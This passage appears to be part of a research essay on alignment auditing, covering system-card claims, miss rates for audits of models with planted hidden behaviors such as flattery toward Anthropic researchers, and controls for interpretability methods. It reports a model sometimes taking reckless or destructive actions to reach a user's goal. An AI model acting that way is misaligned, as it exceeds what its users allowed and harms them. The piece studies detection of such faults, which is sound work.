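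Claude Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. In the model's card, Anthropic wrote that its interpretability analyses "indicate that it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic did not mention a control in that statement. A representation of wrongdoing might be active merely because the transcript describes something destructive. To test this, researchers could have the model read about the same actions in another agent's transcript, or in a case where the user had permitted them. If the representation is just as active there, it reflects the subject of the text rather than the model's assessment of its own conduct.

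In the executive summary of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, Anthropic again judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be low. It also wrote that external testing agreed with its findings, but this referred to findings about the model's ability to speed up AI research. METR (2026), an independent organization that evaluates AI models, had access to Opus 5.5 for ten business days and concentrated on that ability. It did not try to assess the model's alignment, so its results are not evidence for or against Anthropic's conclusion about misalignment.

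*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* criticizes an earlier assessment on related grounds. Many of the evaluators were models from the same family as the one being tested, so their agreement could reflect shared assumptions. The paper concludes that Anthropic stated some of its verdicts more confidently than its methods justify, but does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

### How much it means to find nothing

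The controls so far test positive findings. When a method finds nothing, the relevant number is its miss rate, the share of real faults it would overlook. Researchers can estimate this rate by planting behaviors in a model and counting how many the method misses. Randomizing the weights doesn't work for this, because a random network has no fault to find.

Suppose auditors find 20 planted behaviors out of 20. If the true miss rate is m and the 20 results are independent, the probability of this perfect record is $(1-m)^{20}$. The largest miss rate that is still compatible with the record at 95 percent confidence makes this probability 0.05:

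$$(1-m)^{20}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad m=1-0.05^{1/20}\approx0.14$$

Even with a perfect record, the auditors could thus be missing up to 14 percent of such behaviors. If they had found only 18 of the 20, the limit would be 28 percent. They would need 59 successes without a miss to bring the limit below 5 percent, and 299 to bring it below 1 percent.

The results also have to be independent. An agent that solved all 56 AuditBench models would appear to have a miss rate of at most 5 percent. But these models contain only 14 different behaviors, and an agent that can find flattery in one model can probably find it in the other three. With 14 independent results, the upper limit on the miss rate is 19 percent. Repeated runs on the same model add even less, because they share the method's blind spots. For example, one AuditBench behavior was to give researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback,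 and none of the tools that used activations helped an agent find it.

The miss rate matters because developers draw conclusions from clean results. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, one step in the argument is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment "is unlikely given our alignment assessment". Bayes' theorem gives the weight such an assessment deserves. Let π be the probability of a fault before the assessment, and assume for simplicity that there are no false alarms. After a clean result, the probability is

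$$\frac{\pi m}{\pi m+(1-\pi)}$$

For a starting probability of 10 percent, chosen only as an example, the results are:

| Miss rate | Probability of a fault after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 14% | 1.5% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 78% | 8.0% |

The last row uses the measured average success rate over all tools, 22.2 percent, on the hardest AuditBench models, which were trained on demonstrations and then with KTO. An auditor who succeeds that rarely learns very little from a clean result. Anthropic's assessment may be much more thorough than a short investigation by one agent. The company also gives three other arguments for the same claim, including its experience with earlier models.

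These figures apply only to faults like the planted ones. If half of the faults that could arise in real training are of another kind, which the auditors always miss, the 14 percent limit becomes 0.5 · 14 + 0.5 · 100 = 57 percent. Nobody knows the real proportion. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways, because good results on one type of model often did not carry over to the others. Anthropic says one limitation of its own argument is that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find than it expects.

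### Which error each control detects

Planted behaviors cannot replace the controls from earlier research, because each control detects a different error:

| Control | Error it can expose | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The method gives the same result for a network that has learned nothing | Whether a better result on the trained network comes from the property in question or from something related, such as the topic |
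| Shuffled labels | A probe has memorized its examples, or a saliency map does not depend on what the labels mean | Whether the network uses the information |
| Random directions | Any change of the same size to the activations has the same effect | Whether directions for unrelated concepts would also have this effect |
| Partly random tool | A high score does not require the tool to have learned its latents | Whether the latents of a tool with a higher score are the right ones |
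| New seed | The finding depends on the tool's random starting weights | Whether a finding that reappears is correct |
| Simpler tool | The task does not need the method | Whether the method helps where the simpler tool fails |
| Planted behavior | The method misses a fault that is known to exist | Whether it would find faults of other kinds |

A reviewer needs controls with random weights and a new seed to report that a latent for deception exists. The reviewer also needs to compare the effects of steering with other directions to report that the latent influences behavior. For a claim that a model does not deceive, only tests on planted behaviors come close to a suitable control, and a method that passed all the other controls could still have a high miss rate.

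### Discarding a method or limiting its use

Hardly anyone in this debate wants to discard sparse autoencoders. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind went furthest, giving fundamental research on them a lower priority. Their reasons included the harmful-intent result, other groups' reported failures at steering and at removing knowledge from a model, and the fact that the successes mostly involved simple or contrived tasks. They argued that if autoencoders were a large advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat the alternatives. They concluded that researchers had probably invested too much in autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for examining data and investigating unexplained behavior.

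Kantamneni and colleagues limited their conclusion to the tasks they tried. Li and colleagues wrote that verbalizers are potentially promising but need controlled tests.

Marks agreed that some hopes for autoencoders had failed, above all the hope of listing everything a model represents and checking the list for dangers. He had never thought interpretability needed such a complete and accurate list to be useful. In his view, if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough interpretability should be useful already, and an autoencoder can serve as a sophisticated way of grouping activations. But he draws a harsher conclusion than the DeepMind group when an autoencoder loses to a method that doesn't use interpretability, such as a linear probe used only as a classifier. He takes this as a sign that the whole field is less necessary than researchers had thought.

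The two sides also disagree about which problems need interpretability. Marks estimated that only about 35 percent of its expected value lies in discovering unexpected faults. He saw more value in cases where researchers cannot collect examples that isolate the fault. For instance, a model's answers may reflect what it represents as true or what it predicts people will consider true, and in most conversations the two are the same. A probe needs labeled examples in which they differ, whereas a researcher might recognize the relevant latents without any. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common, because researchers could put the effort they spend on interpretability into creating the examples instead.

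An earlier experiment by Marks and others had seemed to support his position. They used latents, but no gender labels, to remove the influence of gender from a classifier of professions. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too. Marks said this made him less confident that the method would succeed on harder problems, though he still thought almost no other technique could work without labels.
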